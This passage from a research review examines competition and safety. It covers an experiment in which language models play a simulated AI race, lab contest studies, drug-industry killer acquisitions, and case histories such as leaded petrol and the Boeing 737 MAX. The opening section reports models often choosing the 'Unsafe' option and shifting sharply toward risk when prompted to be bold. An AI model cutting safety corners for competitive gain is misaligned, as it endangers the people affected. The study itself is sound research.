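| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The other two models were Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is a good policy for two copies of the same model. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10% but only 7 at 90%, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

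GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it did not play like them. A rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven typical patterns, people used all eleven, while every game by Opus 5 fell into two. If rival companies all relied on the same model, they would therefore tend to be cautious together or reckless together. The experiment did not pair different models, so it does not show what would happen if a cautious model played against a reckless one.

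Instructions had a very large effect on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of the company in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that delegates such a decision to a model would still largely determine the outcome by choosing the model and describing the job. It might do this unintentionally if someone writes "be bold" in a prompt for unrelated reasons.

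It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story could also raise its share of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third. Most of the seven main models were small, cheap versions too, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest systems would do.

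Races did not become steadily more dangerous as the number of companies rose from three to five, although economic models predict that they would. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results are weak evidence against the theory, because only these two models were tested in larger races and the payoffs in each round changed with the number of companies.

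### Falling behind in other contests

Older experiments give better evidence that people who are behind take more risk. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put students into groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, a student received 100 points and could stake any part of them on a gamble with a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Only the student with the most points at the end won the prize of 600 Norwegian kroner. When students saw everyone's results after each round, those who were behind staked 68 points on average and the leaders staked 47. Theories of aspiration levels predict this if students treat the leader's score as their target. Taking more risk when behind was also sensible, since second place paid no more than third.

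Whether a leader should play safe depends on how closely the results of its gamble would match the follower's. Suppose the leader is 1 point ahead, and a gamble wins or loses 5 points with equal probability. If only the follower gambles, the follower wins half the time. If both gamble independently, the follower wins a quarter of the time. If their gambles always succeed or fail together, the follower never wins, so the leader can protect the lead by copying the follower. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested a two-person contest of this type and found that people mostly followed the theory, responding both to the size of the lead and to how closely the gambles were related. When AI developers use similar methods, their gambles may also tend to succeed or fail together, which would give a leader a reason to take the same risky shortcut as a follower.

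Experiments on patent races measure effort instead of risk, and falling behind affects effort differently from risk. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players who were level invested the most, leaders invested less, and followers invested the least. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested a well-known theory in which the leader invests more than the follower and the race turns into a monopoly as the gap grows. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach monopoly.

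These results are compatible with the ones on gambling, because effort costs money and a gamble may not. In the AI race, choosing Unsafe was faster and paid more in every round. A lagging company that can catch up by skipping tests is in a similar position to the players in that race. A company that can catch up only by buying far more computing power may reduce its spending or leave the race.

### Learning from winners

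People in contests also take risks that lower their chance of winning. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave each of four students 100 points and let them bet on a lottery with a 20% chance of success. The student with the most points after the draw won 100 kroner. The best bet is zero, because a student who bets less than the other three wins whenever all three lose. That happens 51% of the time (0.8³), while a student who relies on the lottery succeeds only 20% of the time.

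Most students bet anyway, and in one version 93% bet something in the first round. They bet more when the contest felt more competitive. The average bet was 18 points with two contestants and 37 with four, and it rose to about 51 when the four learned the winner's total after each round. A high winning total in one round led the others to bet more in the next. Students learned from the announcement about a gamble that had succeeded but not about the ones that had failed.

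In economic models of races, firms take too much risk because it is in their interest. These students took too much risk when it was not in their interest, so better incentives alone would not have stopped them. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that contestants took fewer excessive risks as they gained experience, but they apparently learned by trial and error rather than by understanding the contest, and they still took too many at the end.

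More frequent news about rivals may also encourage risk-taking. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy compared students who saw results after every round with students who saw them after every third. Without a contest, frequent results lowered the average stake from 59 points to 49. In the contest, the average stake was higher with frequent results (60 against 55), and the difference was clearest in the first six rounds. But among students who saw results only every third round, those in the contest staked less over the first six rounds than those outside it (47 against 57).

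In an experiment on arms races by Abbink (2019), two players could buy weapons, and the better-armed one could pay to destroy almost all of the other's future earnings. The threat of retaliation deterred attacks more when players could not see each other's stockpiles. But the danger in this experiment was a deliberate attack, and someone who worries about a rival's accident gains nothing from not knowing how careful that rival is.

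Which information players get is probably what matters. Fernández Domingos and Han showed players their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, so a player could see when the rival held back and do the same. AI companies mostly see each other's successful releases, which is closer to the announcement of the winner's total. Requiring companies to disclose their safety tests would let rivals see how cautious they are, as well as how fast they are moving.

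### From players to companies

The stakes in the AI race experiment were tiny. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and players earned a fixed £2 plus at most £5. Players who had a setback lost their winnings from the race but none of their own money. A company that could lose everything its owners have built may well be more careful than these players. The experiment is a better guide to companies that could leave most of the damage to other people, because they too would mainly risk what they hope to win.

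The players also decided alone, with two minutes for each choice and no engineers to object. It is hard to say whether an organisation would do better. A board can ask for more tests and consult people who understand the odds, but managers can also overrule the people who see the danger, as they did before the Challenger launch. Experiments with management teams that include a safety officer would test this more directly than any of these contests.

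Another limitation is that every player in the AI race had a rival. Choosing Unsafe earned more points in each round anyway, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. A comparison group playing for the same points without a rival would have helped measure this.

### Private and shared risk

The most important difference between the AI race and the economic models is that a setback in the race hurt only the company that had taken the risk. Suppose instead that either company's setback also wiped out its rival. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe would both survive 81% of the time (0.9²), and each could expect 55 points instead of 61. Both would now want the race to stop, because each would get 59 points if both chose Safe. But Unsafe would still be the better choice for each player, whatever the other did. Against a Safe rival,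 it would bring 109 points, compared with 59 for Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it would bring 55, compared with 5 for Safe.

The experiment probably understates how much harm a race can do, because it makes the risk private. But it may overstate how reckless a lagging company would be, because it exempts losers from setbacks, whereas a real company that cuts corners and still comes second can cause a disaster.

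In an experiment by Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2017), groups of four repeatedly chose whether to pay towards jointly reducing their risk of random losses. Players cooperated more, and more steadily, when contributions made a loss less likely than when contributions made it smaller. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety work that aims to prevent disasters. However, players who had refused to contribute were more likely to start after a loss had occurred, and companies cannot learn this way if the first loss destroys them.

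A game in *Climate Games*, by Andrews, Delton and Kline, is closer to the situation AI developers face, because the players create the danger themselves. Six people first decide how much money to take from a common pool, and then how much of that money to spend on preventing a disaster. Taking more makes the disaster more likely and more expensive to prevent. A similar experiment on AI races would let players choose how fast to develop the technology and then how much of their earnings to spend on safety, with one disaster ending the game for everyone.

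## Surveys and statistics on competition, safety and shelved innovations

Laboratory contests cannot show how often real companies shelve competing projects or cut corners to stay ahead. The best records on shelving come from the drug industry, where commercial databases track each project through the same stages of development, whoever owns it.

### Buying drug projects to end them

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if its buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same disease through the same biological mechanism. For example, two blood-pressure drugs would overlap if both block calcium channels. About 23% of acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own.

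In any year, a drug project that nobody had bought had about a 19.9% chance of recorded progress, such as a new clinical trial. After an acquisition, the chance was 17.5% if the buyer had no overlapping drug and 13.4% if it did, which is 23.4% lower than without overlap. This estimate compares each project with itself before the sale, and with other projects of the same age, disease and mechanism. The gap was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, and among buyers whose own patent had more than five years left. In both situations the buyer had more profit to protect, which fits a motive to buy projects and shelve them.

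Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how many buyers meant to end the project from the start. Suppose that a share n of overlapping acquisitions have no chance of further development and that the rest do as well as other acquired projects. Then

13.4% = (1 − n) × 17.5%,

so n is about 23%. Since 23% of acquisitions overlap, about 5.3% of all acquisitions are "killer acquisitions". If the harmless ones would instead have done as well as projects that nobody bought, the figure is 7.4%. That is 46 to 63 acquisitions a year.

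Cunningham and colleagues call these estimates conservative, but that is true only if the wish to protect profits explains the whole gap. Most drug projects stop regardless of who owns them. After the sale, 71% of acquired projects made no recorded progress even when the buyer had no overlapping drug, compared with about 86% when the buyer had one. A single abandoned project is therefore very weak evidence of a killer acquisition.

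Some of the gap could have innocent causes. *Killing Innovation?*, a law journal article, suggests that a buyer may want a backup for its own project, or may discover from the combined trial data that both drugs have the same side effect, in which case ending the project protects patients.

Cunningham and colleagues tested several such explanations. The gap did not shrink when the company for sale had only one project, so buyers were not just picking the best of several. Overlapping projects were not slowing down before the sale, and they did not sell for less, as would be expected if they were failing. Only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, so it is unlikely that most buyers wanted the staff. None of these tests rules out that buyers learned something discouraging after the purchase, but that would not obviously explain why the gap is concentrated where the buyer faces little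 competition.

The strongest sign of intent is the size of the deals. American companies must notify the antitrust authorities of acquisitions above a threshold value. Overlapping deals clustered just below that threshold, while other deals did not. Just below it, 1.8% of the drugs eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1% just above it. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison at an invented threshold, they found no significant difference. An innocent wish to avoid a long review could explain the clustering, but not why so few of the drugs just below the threshold reached the market.

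Killer acquisitions make up an estimated 5.3% or 7.4% of all acquisitions, and the same calculations give 23% or 33% of overlapping acquisitions. *Killing Innovation?* treats the first two figures as shares of overlapping acquisitions when it argues that 92% to 95% of these do not appear to be purely killer acquisitions. An authority that investigated every overlapping deal would still be wrong more often than right, but it would be wrong much less often than the article implies.

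In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) found 240 drug deals from 2014 to 2018 that brought closely overlapping projects together. The deals included acquisitions, licences and research agreements. In 183 of them, at least one overlapping project later stopped. After setting aside projects that had apparently stopped for technical or clinical reasons, they were left with 89 deals, or 37% of the total, that deserved further scrutiny. (Another part of the study puts this at 92 deals.) They then examined a selection by hand and usually could not tell whether the buyer had meant to remove a competitor, because the evidence would be in internal company documents. The 37% is therefore a share of unexplained cases, not an estimate of how many acquisitions were made to end a project.

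Stopping such deals could also discourage invention. *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (Barnett, 2024) argues that the prospect of being bought helps start-ups raise money for research, and that regulators have acted on thin evidence. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this makes the deals' overall effect on society ambiguous, but doubt that killer acquisitions are the best way to encourage invention. They also warn that their method would be harder to use in the technology sector, where data are scarcer and buyers often want a start-up's employees.

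### Late innovation and unused patents

Companies can also hold back their own products. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved to smaller drives and newcomers adopted them sooner than established firms. His model includes three influences on when firms adopted the smaller drives. An established firm loses sales of its old drives when it launches new ones, it may want to launch early to keep newcomers out, and its costs may differ from theirs. Igami fitted the model to the firms' actual decisions, then calculated what would have happened if new drives had not reduced sales of old ones.

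Igami found that lost sales of old drives explained at least 51% of established firms' delay, even though these firms had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first. This supports Arrow's replacement effect over Christensen's account, in which managers listened too closely to their existing customers. The main weakness is that he inferred the firms' motives from a model in which they calculate correctly and look far ahead. If managers were slow because they misread the market, his estimate for lost sales could include part of that delay.

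Unused patents are common, but most are poor evidence of suppression. In the PatVal survey, Paola Giuri and colleagues (2007) asked the inventors of about 9,000 European patents how their employers used them. About 36% of the patents were unused. Roughly half of those served to block competitors, and the rest were simply "sleeping". A blocking patent may protect a product that the company does sell, by covering a close substitute that nobody would otherwise bother to make. A sleeping patent may cover an idea that never worked well enough to sell. The inventors also may not have known why managers left a patent unused. The survey shows that sleeping patents like Gilbert's are common in practice, but it doesn't measure how many would have been worth using.

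### Faster and worse science

Scientists who compete to publish first face a choice similar to that of companies in a technological race. Spending more time improves the work but gives rivals a chance to finish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this choice among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public database records when teams worked on each structure and how well the result fits the experimental data, so quality can be measured objectively.

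Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what researchers could have known before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than structures at the 10th. Teams finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical structure at the 90th percentile was worse than about three quarters of those at the 10th.

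The main alternative explanation for this result is that important proteins may also be harder to solve. Controlling for complexity barely changed the estimates. Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups that were tasked with mapping a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the cause, the quality of these groups' work on promising proteins should have fallen just as much, but it fell less. These groups may have differed in other ways, such as their equipment. In a separate survey experiment, however, researchers who were told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

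Researchers also seem to fear losing a race more than they should. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the effect of losing. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. The 877 structural biologists in their survey put their chance of being beaten at 27%, and overestimated both the chance and the penalty. Some of the rush may therefore come from poor information about rivals, which better estimates could correct without changing the rewards.

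Later teams eventually repaired most of the poor structures. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, because improving a structure usually takes a new experiment. A bad protein structure harms few people before someone corrects it, but developers of a technology that could cause a catastrophe may not get a chance to correct their mistakes.

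### Whether customers want the safer product

Competition can also weaken safety checks when customers would rather not have them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. In California, Thomas Hubbard (2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

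The main weakness of the New York result is that neighbourhoods with many garages may have better-maintained cars, but that would not easily explain why garages lost more of the customers whose cars they failed. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution, so garages compete by being lenient.

In medicine, poor quality usually harms the customer. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (2000), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied elderly Americans who had suffered heart attacks. In 1991, patients in the areas with the least hospital competition were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the areas with the most. Good hospitals attract patients, which changes how concentrated a market looks, so Kessler and McClellan measured competition by where patients would be expected to go based on distance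 instead of where they went. Competitive areas could still differ in other ways that affect survival.

Even in medicine, competition does not always help. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that when English hospitals competed for contracts in the 1990s, death rates after heart attacks rose in more competitive areas while waiting times fell. Buyers could see waiting times, but death rates were not published. The English hospitals also negotiated their prices, while the American hospitals were paid fixed prices for heart attack patients and could not attract them by charging less.

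These results suggest that competition improves safety when buyers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A risk of AI catastrophe meets neither condition, so it resembles the emissions-test case more than the chatbot errors in Tsoy's model.

### Competition and the amount of innovation

Some competition may be needed for innovation, but too much could discourage it. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) explain why in *Competition and Innovation*, using a model of two firms that are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose that level firms earn 4 each, while a leader earns 10 and a laggard nothing. A level firm gains 6 by moving ahead, and a laggard gains 4 by catching up. If fiercer competition cuts level firms' profits to 1 each, these gains become 9 and 1. Level firms then try harder to get ahead, but laggards have little reason to catch up.

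As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, following an upside-down U. When competition is weak, firms in most industries have similar technology, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already strong, one firm soon gets ahead of its equals, so most industries have a laggard and more competition slows innovation.

Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation peaked near the middle of the range of competition they observed. Since a successful invention can raise margins, they also used changes from outside the industry, such as privatisations and the European single market, to isolate the effect of competition.

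Later tests have not consistently found the same curve. Aamir Rafique Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data. Juan Correa (2012) re-examined the British data and found a positive relationship until the early 1980s and none afterwards. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2016) found that competition from Chinese imports appears to have increased patenting by European firms, but David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced patenting by American firms.

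The mechanism has stronger support than the curve, because evenly matched firms also tend to invest the most in laboratory experiments. The mechanism suggests that a few closely matched frontier AI developers will innovate quickly. Patent counts can't show whether that is desirable, because they include dangerous and harmless inventions alike.

### Why companies adopt AI

Fear of rivals is a common reason for adopting AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM's Institute for Business Value, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. But just 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". The executives reported that only a quarter of their AI projects in recent years had produced the expected return.

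Companies also use AI for more ordinary reasons, such as efficiency. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of about 2,000 managers and employees, 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, and 80% said efficiency was one of the aims. About half of those whose organisations used AI had seen at least one harmful result, most often from inaccurate output.

IBM and McKinsey sell help with adopting AI, and their respondents are not a random sample of companies. Executives may also find it easier to blame competitors than to admit that they followed a fashion. The survey figures do not separate companies by how much pressure they faced from rivals, so they cannot show whether companies under more pressure have more accidents. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a close rival adopted AI, to see whether they hurried or tested less.

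### Expert estimates of the danger from AI competition

No statistics exist on how often an AI race leads to catastrophe, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study. In this kind of study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated up to 24 risks, skipping any they didn't know about.

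One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. The description of these precautions was deliberately brief, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

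A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so the 16.6% is not the chance of mass death. Adding it to the 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities could count the same disaster twice, for example if a company rushed to release a dangerous model.

The confidence interval describes how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a good forecasting record. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, although some tournaments defined catastrophe much more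 strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

The experts' ranking of the risks also depended on the question. When all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, the five most common answers, led by weapons and cyberattacks, did not include competitive dynamics. This may be because people think of a race as a cause of other disasters and name the disasters instead.

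## Case histories of suppression and of adoption despite warnings

Enough memoranda, notebooks and official findings survive from five well-known cases to examine whether the firm calculated its own interest correctly, relied on poor information or gave way to pressure from competitors. AT&T and Kodak have been accused of holding back useful inventions. The makers of leaded petrol went ahead despite warnings, as did Boeing with the 737 MAX. The chemical company DuPont defended a harmful product for more than a decade and then gave it up.

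### AT&T and magnetic recording

The engineer Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, that stored speech on magnetised steel tape. For six months in 1934, callers to the laboratory heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message. AT&T decided not to sell the machine, and few American homes had an answering machine before the 1980s.

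The technology worked. In 1900 the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had shown a machine that recorded speech on steel wire, but such wire usually had to run at six to ten feet per second. Hickman used a thin tape and magnetised it through its thickness instead of along its length. He reports in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* that 16 inches per second was enough for this tape, or 8 for speech, and that a nine-inch coil held half an hour of sound.

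The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook and the company's memoranda in the Bell archives, and published his study, *Suppressing Innovation*, in 1993. Managers feared that people would telephone less if the other person might be recording them. Air & Space Magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* quotes an executive who predicted in 1930 that such a device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". According to Communications of the ACM's *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, the memoranda warned that businessmen would worry about recordings being used to undo written contracts, and that callers would avoid obscene or ethically dubious subjects. One estimate was that about two-thirds of all calls involved such subjects. AT&T also wanted to keep equipment it did not control off its lines.

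A monopolist could reasonably shelve the machine even if it thought these fears were probably exaggerated. Suppose answering machines would have earned AT&T 2 for every 100 it earned from calls. If its managers saw a 10% chance that recording would drive away a third of all calls, the expected loss was 3.3, more than the gain of 2, and they were right to refuse. This is the replacement effect again, with call revenue at risk. But the forecast was badly wrong, since people kept telephoning after tape recorders became common. The trial at Bell Laboratories tested whether the machine worked, which was no longer the main question. AT&T could have tested the effect on calls by leasing machines in one city and counting the calls there.

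A competitor might have exposed the mistake, but AT&T controlled the network. For years, the company and its federal regulator forbade customers to use other firms' answering machines, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. In 1936 AT&T offered a substitute service that forwarded calls to live operators instead of recording them. Meanwhile, German engineers developed magnetic tape, which reached America after the Second World War. According to Morton's *Answering Machines*, Bell companies began leasing answering machines in 1950, and most remaining restrictions ended with AT&T's break-up in 1984. Morton also notes that falling costs had stimulated demand by the mid-1970s, so the decision of the 1930s does not explain the whole delay.

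AT&T suppressed the product by keeping a workable version off the market and discouraging others from selling one, but it did not hide the science. In 1937 its technical journal published Hickman's paper, which explained the method in detail and listed German articles from 1935 on a competing machine, the Magnetophon. Popular accounts exaggerate the secrecy. Gizmodo, for example, says the research was concealed for more than sixty years.

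### Kodak and digital photography

Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975 and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. In the popular story, its managers suppressed the camera to protect film sales. They had a motive, because Kodak sold cameras cheaply and made most of its money on film. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) traces Kodak's profits to this strategy, which its founder, George Eastman, adopted early on.

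Suppose Kodak earned 10 a year from a customer's film purchases and would make a one-time profit of 5 by selling that customer a digital camera. Kodak would lose money by selling the camera to someone who would otherwise have kept buying film. But if a rival was about to sell that person a digital camera anyway, Kodak would lose the film income regardless and would do better to take the 5. Suppressing the technology could be profitable only while no other firm was able to sell it.

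Kodak had no way to keep competitors out of digital cameras. Colour film needed up to 24 layers of chemicals, laid down on fast-moving plastic in the dark, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak in making it. But digital cameras used general-purpose electronics, and Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, writes that a good engineer could buy all the parts and put a camera together. Kodak was therefore like Gilbert's monopolist who tries to buy up every design for a toaster.

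Kodak's record also contradicts the popular story. Vinokurova and Kapoor describe early and sustained investment in digital photography, which produced high-resolution sensors, colour filters and image compression methods. Research spending alone would prove little, since AT&T also paid for Hickman's work, but Kodak sold digital cameras and had the largest market share in the mid-2000s. The mass market arrived late, with world sales first reaching a million cameras a year in 1999. By then so many companies had entered that falling prices made it hard for any of them to stay profitable. Camera phones then took most of the market.

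Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he has a reason to defend its managers. He says they constantly tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film, but kept quiet about it in public to avoid hastening the decline. He has no firsthand experience of the 22 years at Kodak between the first digital camera and his arrival. Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, commented on Shih's article that those earlier years were the important ones.

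Kodak's managers made errors of judgment. Shih concedes that they failed to see how badly digital photography would damage photo printing, which Kodak's retailers depended on. The company had also tried to rely less on film by moving into copiers and medicines, and paid $5.1 billion for the drug maker Sterling in 1988. But it sold both businesses between 1994 and 1996 to concentrate on photography, a few years before film sales began to fall.

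Some of Kodak's reluctance to give up film was probably sound calculation, even though the company later went bankrupt. Film was still earning billions, and Shih argues that Kodak had no other product ready to replace it. A firm whose main business is disappearing can serve its owners well by collecting the remaining profits, even if the firm does not survive. Competition explains most of Kodak's failure to earn money from digital cameras, and deliberate suppression explains very little of it, at least from the 1990s onwards.

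### Leaded petrol

On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors (GM) laboratory in Ohio added tetraethyl lead to an engine's fuel. The engine ran more quietly and with more power because the lead prevented knocking, a form of uneven burning. According to the historian Kovarik (2021), GM rushed the fuel to market under the name "Ethyl", expecting vast profits and facing very few health regulations.

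Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. When GM began selling leaded gasoline, one public health expert called lead a serious menace, and another called concentrated tetraethyl lead a "malicious and creeping" poison. GM and its partner, Standard Oil of New Jersey, dismissed the warnings. In October 1924, about two dozen workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, developed severe lead poisoning. Many became so violent that they had to be forced into straitjackets. Kovarik reports in Scroll.in that six died in Bayway and 11 more died at GM and DuPont plants around the same time.

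Thomas Midgley, who led the research at GM, insisted that no additive other than tetraethyl lead would do. In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) says the industry's claim that it had no alternative was false. Mixing petrol with alcohol or benzene also reduced knocking, and Midgley had worked on alcohol blends himself. These blends needed a large share of alcohol or benzene, whereas less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead could treat a gallon of petrol. GM could also patent the use of lead, but could not stop others from selling alcohol.

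Pressure from rivals is a poor explanation for the decision. GM was well behind Ford in the early 1920s, and better fuel would let it build more powerful engines. But GM and Standard Oil profited by controlling the additive, which they wanted to sell for every make of car, so its success gave GM little advantage over Ford.

Poor information explains part of what happened. The factory deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill, but nobody had measured the effects of breathing small amounts in exhaust fumes over many years. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) write that this raised the question of whether industry had to prove a new substance safe or health experts had to prove it dangerous. The US Surgeon General held a conference in 1925, and sales stopped while a committee investigated. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, although it wanted research to continue.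 Industry then paid for much of that research, and Kovarik argues that it financed scientists willing to support its position.

Leaded petrol made up 90% of American petrol from 1930 to 1976. The harm emerged slowly over decades of use because the damage built up gradually and almost everyone was exposed, leaving few unexposed people for comparison. This is a problem for Gans's argument that society can learn about a technology by using it. Type Investigations (2000) reports that Americans' average blood lead levels fell by more than 75% as leaded petrol disappeared. It also cites a 1985 government study's estimate that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

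The executives of 1921 could not have known these figures, but they knew that the substance was toxic and that other fuels existed. Most of the harm would fall on people who had no claim on company profits. A firm calculating only its own gains and losses would have made the same choice, and would have had little reason to pay for research that might end its sales.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering replacing its competing 737 with an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. A month later, Boeing's board approved a 737 with new engines instead of a new aircraft. Shareholders later sued the company's directors over their oversight of safety.

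The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original design, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) records. A derivative was faster to develop than a new aircraft, and airlines could save money if their pilots needed little retraining. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required flight simulator training.

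The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

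According to AirInsight (2020), House investigators concluded that Boeing had either inadequately addressed or dismissed internal concerns about MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

The Lion Air crash was a much clearer warning. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, estimated that without a repair the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45 years in service. That average of one every three years may have seemed to leave time to correct the software. Boeing and the FAA let the planes keep flying, and the Ethiopian crash followed about three months after the estimate.

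Competition explains Boeing's hurry and its choice of a derivative, but not the single sensor, since the plane already carried two and later versions of MCAS compare them. Self-interest is also a weaker explanation than in the case of leaded petrol, because Boeing would have done better to pay for simulator training. It lost billions of dollars, and its best-selling jet was grounded (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

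The most likely explanation is that the people who could have stopped the project did not know about the danger or were not persuaded of it. This fits Cyert and March's theory well. Teams had targets for cost, schedule and pilot training, and a rare sensor failure would not make any of them miss a target before the plane was in service. But a lack of information does not excuse everyone involved, because anyone who conceals a problem knows at least part of it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the main causes in the committee's report, along with production pressures and faulty assumptions.

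WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the committee's final report. Their evidence of production pressure is hard to weigh without a comparison, because teams that build safe aircraft also work to deadlines and compete with Airbus.

### DuPont and chlorofluorocarbons

DuPont sold Midgley's other invention, the refrigerator coolant Freon, for decades. Freon was one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies also used in spray cans and foam and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of America's CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer.

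DuPont soon pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The table compares its later positions with the evidence, drawing mainly on *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997).

| Date | Evidence on ozone | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Scientists predict a loss of 16% | Helps organise an industry alliance against further rules |
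| 1982–83 | Scientists reduce the prediction to 2–4% | Withdraws funding for research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | British scientists find a hole over Antarctica, of disputed cause | Supports international limits on production |
| 4 March 1988 | Aircraft measurements link chlorine to the hole | Rejects the need for "dramatic" cuts |
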